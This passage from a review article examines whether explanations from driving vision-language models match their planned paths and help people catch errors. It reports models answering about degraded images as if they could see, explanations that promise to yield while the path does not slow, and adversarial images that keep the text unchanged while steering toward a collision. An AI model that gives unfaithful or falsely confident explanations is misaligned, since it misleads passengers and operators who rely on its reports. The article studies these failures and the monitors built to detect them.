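Dolphins, a model built for driving, scored higher without images on both prediction and planning. The very low prediction scores of Qwen2-VL and DriveLM are the most reassuring results in the table, since a model shouldn't be able to predict what a particular car will do without images. Planning scores fell by 5 to 19 points for half of the 12 models. For the other half, they rose or fell by less than 4 points, perhaps because advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any scene.

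The questions also contain clues to their answers, because they identify an object by its camera and its position in the image. If a car is at the edge of the rear camera's view, for example, a model can guess what it is likely to be doing without seeing the image. On three-option multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0% of the time with images and 59.5% without. People who saw the images were right 93.3% of the time.

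The multiple-choice results do not all support the same conclusion. On four-option questions about the car's own behaviour, GPT-4o scored 25.5% with images and 24.0% without. Guessing would give 25%, so the images had not improved its score, and removing them could not be expected to lower it.

On the questions about how objects were moving, people chose the right option 93.3% of the time, but the judge gave them a score of only 47.7 because it rewards explanations and they hadn't written any. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that comparing this score with the models' scores is unfair. The low score also gives some idea of how much of a model's score can come from its prose.

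The most worrying result for verification is that the models usually answered questions about degraded images as if they could see, without mentioning the fault. A remote operator with the same picture would get a confident sentence about traffic and no warning that the model had guessed. When the question mentioned the fault, by referring to the snowy day or the crashed camera, most models became less accurate, partly because some now replied that they couldn't determine the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 13 points both for dark images and for crashed cameras.

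LingoQA includes a similar check. Marcu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on their questions and answers without any images, and Lingo-Judge still marked 38.8% of its answers correct, compared with 60.8% for their model with five frames. Researchers who report a score for generated explanations could easily add the score of a model trained without images. A gap between the two scores is evidence that the text depends on the scene, but it doesn't show whether the car's path depends on the text.

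### People rating explanations

Kim and colleagues had three judges rate each explanation their 2018 model generated for 250 stretches of video. The judges chose from four marks, ranging from "correct and specific/detailed" to "major error", and an explanation counted as correct if at least two judges chose one of the top two marks. Between 62.4% and 66.0% of explanations counted as correct, depending on the version of the model. Other judges rated the model's descriptions of what the car was doing, and more than 90% of those counted as correct. The model could evidently describe a manoeuvre much better than it could explain one, which makes sense because the generator receives the controller's predictions as input.

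The differences between versions are tiny. Of 250 cases, the weakly aligned version passed in 165, the rationalization in 160 and the strongly aligned version in 156. CIDEr ranked the strongly aligned version above the rationalization. With so few cases, neither order means much, and the ratings give no good reason to think that people find introspective explanations more convincing than rationalizations.

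The judges saw explanations without the accompanying descriptions, so that one rating wouldn't influence the other. This also meant they couldn't notice when the two contradicted each other. A passenger who hears "the car is speeding up because the light is red" can tell that something is wrong, but a judge who reads only "because the light is red" beside a video of a red light will mark it correct.

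Omeiza and colleagues came closer to testing whether people notice errors. They showed 20 British drivers twelve four-second clips from the London drives, three for each of four manoeuvres. Each clip came with an explanation from a model that identifies the car's action correctly 75% of the time. On average, 14 of the 20 drivers gave an explanation for a stop the top mark, "correct", but only 2.3 did so for a change to the right-hand lane.

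In one such failure that the researchers print, the car was changing lanes, but the model classified the action as moving ahead and produced "Traffic light is green on ego's lane, so ego moves straight" ("ego" is the car itself). The explanation is fluent and the light may well have been green, but viewers can reject it because they can see the car moving sideways. This is encouraging for verification, although an action already under way is easier to check than a forecast.

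At that accuracy, about three of the twelve clips would have had a wrong prediction, and probably more among the lane changes. Omeiza and colleagues don't report separate ratings for right and wrong predictions. Their model also outputs its uncertainty, and they trusted the failed explanation less because its value, 0.83, was the highest of their four examples. But the median over the whole test was 0.95, so a car that warned passengers only about the more uncertain half of its explanations would not have flagged this one.

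The PIE++ ratings are much more favourable but much less informative. Khindkar and colleagues had five people watch each video twice, with the intent label and the reasons that annotators had ticked, and then answer "Yes", "Confusing" or "No" to five questions about the reasons. They answered "Yes" 100% of the time for completeness, 99% for correctness, 98% for usefulness and 97% for reliability. The remaining question was whether the reasons would improve their trust in the model if they were driving a car with such predictions, and they answered "Yes" 98% of the time.

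The five raters in this study approved reasons that people had chosen to fit other people's labels, and no model was involved. Khindkar and colleagues nonetheless conclude that such explanations "improve trust in users of such systems". Their model, MINDREAD, predicted reasons with 72.4% accuracy, so its users would often see worse reasons than the ones the raters approved.

*UniDrive* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main hazard in a scene, suggests what the driver should do, and gives the coordinates of a box around the hazard. Twenty-five licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 compared its explanations with those of an older model, Video-LLAMA, for 30 difficult scenes. They saw the two explanations side by side in random order and chose the better one on three criteria.

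| | Chose UniDrive | Chose Video-LLAMA | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More useful for a safe decision | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Describes the scene more accurately | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| Would trust more in their own car | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

Drivers clearly preferred UniDrive, but the better of two explanations can still be wrong. Trust also seems to have depended on more than accuracy. Each row covers 750 choices, and drivers chose UniDrive in 615 of them for trust and 576 for accuracy. In at least 39 cases, then, a driver trusted UniDrive more without finding its description more accurate. Something else about the text, perhaps its detail or tone, must have influenced them.

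Gao and colleagues also publish two of UniDrive's failures, one of which would test verification well. A pedestrian is walking in the car's lane, and the annotated advice is to brake. UniDrive picks out a different object and produces "A dark vehicle is parked on the right...move slightly and pass." A vehicle is parked there, so a reader who checks the sentence against the scene will find it accurate. To catch the error, the reader has to notice the pedestrian, whom the text never mentions. Gao and colleagues don't say whether any of the 30 scenes contained a failure like this.

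One suggested reason people liked UniDrive's explanations is that they identify the hazard and give the reader something to check. This is plausible, and the box around the hazard could help a reader check the prediction, as the highlighted route through the maze does in Fok and Weld's example. The study can't confirm this because the two models it compared differ in many ways. A better comparison would use the same sentences with and without boxes. Overlap scores can't show whether the boxes help, since a version of UniDrive that could no longer locate anything had a CIDEr of 276.1, almost the same as the full model's 277.5.

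### What a high rating says about plausibility

All four studies measured opinions of the text, and none measured verification.

| Study | Were wrong predictions shown? | Was there a condition without explanations? | What did raters decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-X | No predictions shown | No | Whether a reason was correct |
| London commentary | Probably, but not reported separately | No | How correct an explanation was |
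| PIE++ | No, only human labels | No | Whether they approved of human reasons |
| UniDrive | Not reported | No | Which of two explanations was better |

Human ratings are the most direct measure of plausibility available. About two-thirds of BDD-X's generated reasons convinced a majority of raters, UniDrive's were more convincing than an older model's, and PIE++'s human-written reasons convinced nearly all raters. Overlap scores measure only how closely a generated reason resembles what annotators wrote, and this resemblance tends to increase with plausibility when the differences between models are large. A good language-model judge is closer to a human rater, but most such judges are not given a view of the road.

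Such ratings would be much more useful for verification if researchers reported the average separately for right and wrong predictions. They already know which predictions were wrong, so they could include a fair number of them. Suppose explanations of right predictions averaged 3.4 out of 4. If explanations of wrong predictions averaged 1.9, the text would be giving readers some warning, and it would be worth testing whether they act on it. If explanations of wrong predictions also averaged 3.4, they would be just as convincing as the others, and making explanations more convincing would probably lead people to accept more errors.

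## Intervention experiments on whether explanations match the action

To find out whether the woman at the crosswalk affected the car's planned path, researchers have to change the explanation or the images and see whether the path changes. Rewriting only the explanation shows whether the path depends on the text, while erasing the woman from the images shows whether the text and the path depend on her. Song and colleagues trained models with and without reasons, which does not test either dependence in a particular trained model.

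### Editing a model's own explanation

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues reported both kinds of experiment on four driving VLAs, which connect text to path in different ways. AutoVLA generates a chain of reasoning and then the path in the same stream of tokens. Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, each generate a single sentence, and a separate component produces the path from the language model's internal state. They tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 trained only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also been trained with reinforcement learning. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene, but its planner receives a summary vector instead of the text.

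The researchers first let each model write its explanation and plan a path. They then gave it the same images, speed history and route with an altered explanation, and had it plan again. They made five kinds of edit:

- *Delete* removes the text.
- *Filler* replaces it with meaningless punctuation of the same length.
- *Mistake* has a language model rewrite the decision, so that "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" becomes a nudge to the right around a truck on the left.
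- *Negate* uses a fixed template to contradict the decision. A sentence about stopping for a pedestrian becomes one about a clear path and no need to stop.
- *Swap* inserts a decision that belongs to another scene.

The first two edits test whether the model needs any text at all, and the other three test whether the content matters.

A path may also shift slightly when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues gave each model a paraphrase of its own explanation and subtracted the effect. If $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned with the original text, $a_T$ the path after edit $T$, and $\mathcal D$ the average displacement between two paths, the effect of the edit is

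$$\Delta_T=\mathcal D(a_T,\,a_{\text{self}})-\mathcal D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\,a_{\text{self}}).$$

Suppose that changing "yield to the pedestrian" to "keep your speed" moves the path by 0.9 metres on average, and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3. Subtracting the paraphrase's shift leaves an effect of 0.6 metres. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. If blanking them moves it by 3 metres, the edit's effect is 20% as large.

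These are the effects of each edit as a share of the blanking effect, calculated from the published displacements. AutoVLA appears twice because the researchers tested it on two sets of scenes.

| Model and test scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Effect of blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
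| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text matters more than its content. Deleting AutoVLA's reasoning moves its path two to three times as far as changing the decision does, even for the change with the largest effect. Changing ORION's decision moves its path no further than paraphrasing it, so its figure for Mistake is slightly below zero. Both models learned to plan with text present, so removing it probably disrupts them much as any unfamiliar input would.

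In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting the sentence has almost no effect, but all three changes to the stated decision move the path, by 14 to 19% of the blanking effect. Only one of the three moves Alpamayo-R1's path. Since the two models share an architecture, Alpamayo-1.5's additional training may have made its path more dependent on the decision in the text, though Manalu and colleagues didn't isolate which part of that training was responsible.

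### How much the path should move

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the coupling is weak, because even the most effective change of decision has only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But this ratio doesn't show how fully a model carried out the new decision. If a car at 50 km/h would have stopped within 30 metres and now keeps its speed, its path over the next 6.4 seconds moves by about 20 metres on average, several times the average effect of blanking. Reversing a nudge within the lane moves the path by a metre or so at most. An average effect of 0.64 metres, the largest for Alpamayo-1.5, could therefore mean that the model carried out nearly every reversed nudge or ignored nearly every cancelled stop. Counting how often the new path matches the new decision would show which happened.

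Whether a car *should* follow an edited explanation is also debatable. When researchers replace the text with a statement that the way is clear, the camera images still show the pedestrian. A model that drove on would pass this test of dependence even though it would hit her, while a model that also used the images would brake and be scored as having an explanation weakly coupled to its path.

If editing the explanation has little effect on the path, there are therefore two possible reasons. The explanation may be unrelated to the model's decision, or it may accurately describe a decision that the model makes without using the text. A speedometer is similarly reliable even though moving its needle by hand doesn't change the car's speed. Editing the text shows whether it affects the path, but to learn whether it is accurate, researchers have to change what it describes.

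### Removing the object from the images

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models by erasing the object that each model cited as important in its explanation, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view and every frame. Leftover shadows or brake-light glare could reveal the object, so they compared three editing tools, had five people rate the results for realism and completeness, and discarded scenes with visible traces. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote a new explanation and planned a new path.

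None of the new explanations cited the missing object as present or relevant. This suggests that the objects in these explanations come from the images rather than from stock phrases. The explanations may therefore help people check what a model has seen, but this result doesn't show that the objects influenced the path.

The planned path didn't always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's first explanation was that the car was nudging right because of a truck stopped on the left. Once the truck was gone, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the planned path stayed nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the pairs by eye but didn't report how common such cases were.

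An unchanged path is also hard to interpret here because the models still received the car's recent motion and could have continued it, as Song and colleagues' blind model presumably did.

### Left, right and the shape of the road

A simpler comparison, without any editing, produced the result that looks worst for the Alpamayo models. Manalu and colleagues took every scene in which a model's explanation included a move to the left or right, and recorded which side the planned path ended on.

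| Model and test scenes | Path ends on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% | not given |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |

The Alpamayo figures are no better than chance. Manalu and colleagues count the other 84 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 as contradictions of its stated direction. That claim is too strong, because the endpoint is a poor measure of a small nudge.

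Bends in the road are one problem. On a curve of radius $R$, a car that stays in its lane for a distance $s$ ends up about $s^2/2R$ to one side of its original heading. At 50 km/h it covers 89 metres in 6.4 seconds, so even a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre puts it 4 metres to the side. If the car also shifts half a metre to the right on a left-hand bend of that radius, it still ends up well to the left. The radius would have to exceed about 8 kilometres for the car to end up to the right of its original heading.

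A nudge is also temporary, since NVIDIA's annotator instructions define it as a brief offset around an obstacle. A car that has passed the obstacle may be back in the middle of its lane after six seconds. The endpoint would then be on the wrong side about half the time, even if the car had moved exactly as the model's explanation described.

Most of the Alpamayo explanations that Manalu and colleagues print describe nudges, but their counts don't separate nudges from turns. AutoVLA's endpoints are 7 metres apart, about two lane widths, so many of its statements probably concern turns, which can be judged well from an endpoint. The comparison between models may therefore partly reflect which manoeuvres their explanations describe. It would be fairer to measure the car's greatest sideways movement relative to its lane, or to compare two paths planned for the same scene, one with "left" in the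 text and one with "right", since a bend in the road would affect both equally. The Mistake edits already include such pairs, but Manalu and colleagues report only how far the path moved, not in which direction.

### What the text reveals about stopping

Speed is a clearer test of whether Alpamayo-1.5's explanations match its actions, because whether a planned path includes a stop doesn't depend on the shape of the road. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAY THE SAME, ACT DIFFERENTLY*, gave a language model the explanations for 1,181 driving clips, without images or paths, and had it predict whether the car would stop within 6.4 seconds on each planned path. It was right for 84.3% of the clips.

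That is better than guessing, but only 24.5% of the paths came to a stop, so predicting "keeps moving" every time would have been right for 75.5%. The published percentages imply that the reader predicted a stop for about 383 clips, and about 140 of those paths kept moving. It predicted continued movement for the other 798 or so, and about 46 of those stopped.

Many of these errors come from vague text rather than contradictions. The 1,181 clips share only 258 different explanations, and 36.9% of the clips have an explanation that also appears with the opposite outcome. The most common explanation, about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead, accompanies 245 clips in which the car plans to travel between 10 and 208 metres, so it fits both slow queues and motorway driving. A passenger could confirm that there is a vehicle ahead but could not tell from the explanation whether the car was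 about to stop.

### Matching is different from depending

An explanation is *consistent* with a path when the path performs the stated manoeuvre. The path *depends* on the explanation when changing the text changes the path. AutoVLA's explanations are largely consistent with its paths, which nearly always end on the stated side. But the paths depend little on the explanations, since swapping in another scene's decision hardly moves them on DriveLM. A likely reason is that AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input. If that instruction is to turn left, the model can write "left" and plan a left turn without either output influencing the other.

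Alpamayo-1.5 may be closer to the opposite case. The content of the text affects its path, but the left-right test, which is too crude to be conclusive, showed no agreement in direction between the two.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the relationship between consistency and faithfulness. It treats an explanation as a chain from the images to a description of the scene, a justification, a decision and finally the path. In the paper's strictest sense, an explanation is faithful only if the images affect the path only through this chain. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, and the images must have no way to bypass the chain and restore the original plan. Every link in a faithful chain is consistent, so an inconsistency shows that the explanation isn't faithful in this sense.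 But consistency alone doesn't prove faithfulness, because a model can have consistent links and still compute the path some other way.

This demanding definition would rule out a car that brakes for a visible pedestrian after someone has falsified its text. Foutter and colleagues train for consistency instead, because training for the definition directly would require interventions throughout training.

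### Rewarding a match

The most direct remedy is to reward a model during training when its text and path agree. NVIDIA does this with fixed rules in software that derives motion labels from the planned path and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is one point if speed and steering both match and zero otherwise, including when the software can't identify a decision in the text. This raised the consistency score from 0.62 after imitation learning to 0.85, but didn't make the car safer by itself. Close encounters occurred in 6.2% of cases, compared with 5.8% when NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning. The rate fell to 3.7% only after NVIDIA added a penalty for collisions.

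A rule of this kind checks the manoeuvre and ignores the reason. "Stop for the pedestrian" and "stop for the red light" earn the same point if the car stops. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check the reason as well. It judges five links:

1. whether the scene description fits the images
2. whether the justification fits the description
3. whether the decision fits the justification
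4. whether the path fits the decision
5. whether the path fits the justification

The researchers trained Pinocchio on judgements from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched the majority view of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the link. They then rewarded a driving model for accurate paths and for explanations that Pinocchio classified as consistent. These are the driving model's results on about 20,000 German scenes, after training on American ones.

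| Training | Average path error | All five links consistent | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Reward for matching reference explanations | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| Reward from Pinocchio and for accurate paths | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio raised overall consistency by 18 points compared with a reward for accurate paths alone. Foutter and colleagues report that path error also rose by about 5%, although the figures in their tables work out to 3.7% for the German scenes and 3.0% for the American ones. That increase is small, but the path still didn't fit the justification in 29% of cases. Part of the improvement may also be an artefact, because Pinocchio learned to imitate Gemini's judgements and Gemini scored the final results. The driving model may therefore have picked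 up habits that Gemini scores highly. Human scores for the final explanations would show how much of the gain is real.

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether consistency helps in emergencies. They inserted hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars into 66 scenes and had Gemini judge the responses. The Pinocchio-trained model's path was appropriate in 31.8% of the scenes and its explanation in 18.2%, but it passed the joint test, which required the response to be properly attributed to the hazard, in only 7.6%. They describe this as 1.6 times the result for Alpamayo-1.5, but the comparison is between five scenes and three, too few to support a ranking.

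A further limitation of rewarding consistency is that a model can earn the reward by changing either its explanation or its planned path. It may learn to follow its explanation when planning, or to write an explanation that fits the path it would have planned anyway. Only an intervention that changes the text and checks whether the path changes can distinguish the two.

### Building the match into the model

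Most driving VLAs write their text first and can't revise it once the path takes shape. *dVLM-AD* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a template with blanks for objects, explanation, behaviour and path, and fills them all in over several rounds. In each round, every part can depend on all the others.

In one example, a conventional model with the same training wrote "slow down" but planned points 1.2, 2.5, 4.7, 8.1 and 12.8 metres ahead, with growing gaps that mean the car would speed up. dVLM-AD also wrote "slow down", and its path stopped after 1.3 metres. On a set of unusual driving scenes, dVLM-AD scored 80.1 for how well its stated behaviour matched its path, compared with 72.8 for the conventional model. The whole gain came from speed, where dVLM-AD scored 74.4 and the conventional model 59.7. Both scored about 86 for steering. In ordinary urban scenes, the overall difference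 was smaller (87.8 against 85.5). The two models started from different base models, so the way they generate text may not explain all of the difference.

Filling in the explanation and the path together makes them agree, but the path can shape the explanation as easily as the reverse. An explanation that has adapted to a path is close to what Kim and colleagues call a rationalization. Ma and colleagues measured agreement but didn't test the direction of influence.

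In *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026), the model chooses one of four speed decisions (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as stopping within 16 metres. The planner receives this decision as a code. During ordinary training it could ignore the code, because each scene has only one recorded path, which can be worked out from the images. The researchers therefore generated an alternative path for each of the other decisions that would be safe and legal in the scene. The same images then have several correct paths, and only the code indicates which one to produce. Training without these alternatives raised the share of frames in which decision and path disagreed from 2% to 25%.

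They compared Commit2Drive with MindDrive, the model on which they built it:

| | MindDrive | Commit2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Stated decision differs from planned path | 83.5% | 1.8% |
| Same, counting only whether the car yields | 19.8% | 0.8% |
| Path follows a decision forced on the model | 27–30% | at least 99% |
| Stated decision differs from how the car then moves | 69.6% | 52.4% |

The first row makes MindDrive look worse than it is. The researchers had to translate its statements into their four decisions, and they counted any speed change of more than 1 metre per second over three seconds as slowing or accelerating. Under this rule, a model that describes a steady speed while gaining 4 km/h contradicts itself, though few passengers would object to such a small change. The second row is a better guide to safety because it counts only disagreements over whether to stop or slow.

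The third row reports the intervention that was missing from the work by Manalu and colleagues, measuring whether the new path does what the new decision requires. If each of the four decisions came up equally often, a path unrelated to the decision would match it about a quarter of the time, so the decision seems to have almost no effect on MindDrive's planner. Commit2Drive's path clearly depends on the decision. However, the planner receives "stop" and a distance, so the test doesn't show whether the woman or the white stripes led the model to stop. The test also doesn't cover steering.

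The last row matters most to a passenger, who sees the car's motion but not its plan. The car replans continually and may replace "slow" with "keep speed" a moment later. Even with Commit2Drive, the car's motion over the next three seconds differs from the stated decision in about half of the frames.

### Checking for mismatches while driving

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes software monitors that check whether explanations match the planned path while the car is moving. Passengers can't make this comparison when the path isn't displayed. At each planning step, the driving model outputs a description of the intended manoeuvre and a path made up of positions and headings, and the monitor compares the two. Zhang and colleagues point out that their own rule for reading a decision from a path could catch Commit2Drive's remaining mismatches in the same way, though they didn't use it for that.

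If a monitor sounds an alarm whenever a model's text and path disagree, the meaning of that alarm depends on which output tends to be wrong. On recorded drives, where the correct decision was known, MindDrive's text and path disagreed in 66.4% of frames. Only the text was wrong in 71% of these conflicts, and only the path in 13%. Both were presumably wrong in the remaining 16%, since two different decisions can't both be correct. An alarm would therefore sound in about two frames out of three, too often to be practical, and the path would be wrong in less than a third of those cases. A monitor is more useful for a model whose outputs rarely disagree, because an alarm is then unusual enough to justify slowing down or alerting an operator.

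A consistency monitor, which checks whether the explanation matches the planned path, cannot catch an error that both share. If glare hides a pedestrian from the cameras, the model may write that the way is clear and plan to drive straight on. The two outputs will agree, but a person looking through the windscreen can catch the error.

### When an unfaithful explanation helps, and when it misleads

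If a woman is stepping off the kerb, the text "no critical agent needs attention" is alarming even if it had no influence on the planned path. The text and the path come from the same images, so a model that missed her when generating the text may also have missed her when planning. The object-removal experiment supports using explanations to spot such failures, since the models stopped citing objects that were no longer visible. An explicit claim that the road is clear is better evidence of a missed pedestrian than an explanation that doesn't mention her, because a one-sentence explanation leaves out most of what the model has detected.

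This only works if errors in the text and errors in the path tend to occur together. For a passenger who judges the car by its explanation, there are four possibilities:

| | The path is right | The path is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation looks right | The passenger accepts a good path | The passenger accepts a bad path |
| The explanation looks wrong | The passenger rejects a good path | The passenger catches the error |

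The top right cell, where the explanation describes safe behavior but the planned action is unsafe, is the dangerous one. When Foutter and colleagues inserted a cyclist into a scene, Alpamayo-1.5 generated an explanation that it would yield, but its plan was to steer without slowing down. A passenger who read that explanation and saw the cyclist would feel reassured. Zhang and colleagues show a simulated drive in which MindDrive's explanations for five successive frames described maintaining a slow or moderate speed, while its planned path accelerated. The vehicle hit a pedestrian 0.4 seconds after the last of those frames. Feng and colleagues found that deliberately manipulated camera images can produce the same mismatch, putting the planned path on a collision course while the explanation stays the same, word for word.

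MindDrive's figures also show that its text might do little to help passengers tell right paths from wrong ones, even if they could always tell whether the stated speed decision was right. Suppose a passenger accepted the path only when that decision was right, and that whenever the text and path agreed, both were right. The second assumption is the most favourable one for the share of right paths accepted. Out of 100 frames, the path would be right in about 81, and the passenger would accept 34 of those, or 42%. The path would be wrong in about 19, and the passenger would accept 9 of those, or 45%.

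## Experiments with drivers and passengers

Unlike the passenger in that calculation, who followed a fixed rule, real passengers watch the road, feel the car move and have opinions about self-driving cars before they get in. Researchers have put people in simulators or shown them videos, given them explanations of the driving, and recorded how they felt, what they understood and how they took over the driving. Such an experiment reveals much less about verification if the car never drives badly, because participants then have no wrong decisions to catch.

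### Wrong explanations of correct driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States simulated rides in a self-driving car. The clips lasted 10 to 30 seconds and included a pedestrian jumping into the road, a tyre going flat at speed and another driver running a red light. As the car acted, an explanation appeared on the dashboard and a synthetic voice read it aloud. Each participant watched nine scenarios three times each. The driving was identical every time, but the explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the three versions were:

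- *Accurate:* "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- *Wrong reason:* "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- *Wrong action and reason:* "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

After each clip, participants gave three ratings from 0 to 10 and chose whether to rely on the car in that situation or take control. The figures in brackets are the estimated effects of the errors compared with an accurate explanation, adjusted for differences between people and between scenarios.

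| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 (−3.24) | 2.20 (−4.16) |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 (−1.46) | 2.84 (−2.29) |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 (−1.08) | 2.71 (−1.85) |
| Would rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% (−11.9 points) | 16.0% (−20.0 points) |

These effects are far too large to be due to chance. Judging from the published standard errors, individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 2.5 points. A wrong reason therefore lowered satisfaction by about 1.3 standard deviations and confidence in the driving by about 0.6, although the driving had not changed.

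People clearly notice explanations that are wrong about something they can see. But Kaufman and colleagues' experiment can't show whether people catch bad decisions, because the car never made one. The last row of the table is close to an acceptance rate for right decisions. That rate fell from 36.5% to 16.0% when the explanations were wrong, so wrong explanations increased underreliance.

A participant who judged the car only by whether its explanation fit the scene could have given the same answers in all 27 viewings as one who also watched how it drove. Both would have given lower ratings when the voice mentioned a cyclist who wasn't there. They would respond differently to a car that correctly mentioned a pedestrian and then failed to slow down, because only the participant who also watched the driving would reject that decision.

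Driving VLAs can produce explanations that give the wrong action but the right reason. Alpamayo-1.5, for example, correctly cited a cyclist but planned a path that didn't slow down. Kaufman and colleagues left such explanations out of their experiment because they thought it implausible that a car would produce one.

The researchers made 27 scenarios but excluded three from the analysis because the car's driving turned out to be imperfect. It had broken the speed limit, crossed the centre line during a turn and yielded improperly. Excluding these clips made sense for a study of explanation errors, but participants' ratings of them could show whether people lost confidence in the car when it drove badly and the explanation was accurate. If each scenario had about the same number of viewings, participants watched the three clips nearly 700 times.

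Errors were also easier to notice in this experiment than on an ordinary ride. Participants saw each scenario three times, so they could compare explanations of the same event, and two-thirds of the explanations they heard were wrong. The participants were young, with a mean age of 23.6. No one watched the clips without explanations, so the results don't show whether accurate explanations made people more willing to rely on the car than they would have been with no explanation.

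### Why a wrong sentence lowers ratings of the driving

Kaufman and colleagues call the fall in confidence surprising, since participants could see that the car was driving well. But the reaction may have been sensible. Someone who hears "cyclist" and sees a pedestrian has learned that something in the system is faulty, and if the fault is in object recognition, the car may drive badly in the next scene.

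Participants also seem to have considered the consequences of the mistaken action. When the voice announced a wrong action that would have caused a crash if the car had taken it, satisfaction fell by a further 0.46 points and confidence in the driving by a further 0.45. There was no significant effect on whether people chose to rely on the car.

A wrong reason lowered comfort more in scenes that participants considered difficult, but less in scenes they considered more harmful. The second result, if real, is counterintuitive, as it would mean people are more tolerant of a wrong reason where a mistake could do the most damage. However, ratings of harm and difficulty were strongly correlated (0.69), and there were only 24 scenarios, so the analysis may not have separated their effects reliably.

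Whether an error in the text is a reason to distrust the driving depends on how the system works. If a vision-language-action (VLA) model drives the car and writes the text, a mistake in the text may also be a warning about the car's path. But if a separate language model only adds commentary, the commentary can be wrong even when the driving system has identified everything correctly. Passengers can distinguish these cases only if they know where the text comes from. *How LLM-Awareness and Explanation Format Shape Driver Experience During AV Anomalies* (2025) addresses part of this question by examining whether knowing that a language model is involved changes drivers' experience when the car behaves abnormally. To assess the effect on verification, it would be useful to test whether this knowledge makes people better at ignoring harmless errors in the text or just makes them trust all of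 it less.

### Explanations too vague to be wrong

A developer could avoid these penalties by making explanations less specific, since an explanation that says "road user" can't mislabel a pedestrian as a cyclist. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, tested this on 39 people wearing virtual-reality headsets in a driving simulator. Each took three rides of about four to five and a half minutes through a simulated city while a voice explained the car's actions and announced what was around it.

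On one ride the explanations were vague. The voice called every pedestrian a "road user", everything else that moved a "vehicle", and a traffic light a "traffic sign", without giving its colour. On the other two rides the explanations were specific and revealed the car's recognition errors. One of these rides had a single mistake in 22 explanations, a car described as a van, and the researchers based this rate on published error figures for real recognition models. On the other, 12 of 24 explanations were wrong. For instance, the voice called a pedestrian a cyclist, and said the car was moving because the traffic light was switched off, although the light was green.

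A computer model drafted the explanations, and the researchers edited them to add or hide errors. The errors never affected the driving. The car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. Passengers couldn't take over, but they could press a button whenever a decision or an explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. After each ride they answered questions on a seven-point scale.

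| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 error in 22 | Specific, 12 errors in 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

On average, passengers felt almost equally safe and equally anxious on the vague ride, which hid the errors, and on the ride that exposed one error. Frequent errors made passengers more anxious than they were on either of the other rides. They also made passengers feel less safe than on the ride with one error, but the difference in perceived safety from the vague ride wasn't statistically significant. The wish to take over differed significantly only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors.

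The published paper summarises the comparison between vague and specific explanations more cautiously than the preprint, *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024). The preprint's abstract claimed that vague explanations made passengers feel less safe. The data are the same in both versions, and a gap of 0.04 points can't support that claim. The published discussion also overstates the result by describing a preference for specific explanations, since nobody asked passengers which they preferred and the ratings barely differ.

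Passengers' comments show a drawback of vague explanations. The general wording was chosen to conceal any mistakes, but one passenger felt less anxious because it was correct and so seemed to show that the car understood its surroundings better. Another wanted to hear whether the light was red or green. That would help passengers verify the car's decision, because "moving because of the traffic sign" sounds the same whether the car has recognised a green light or missed a red one.

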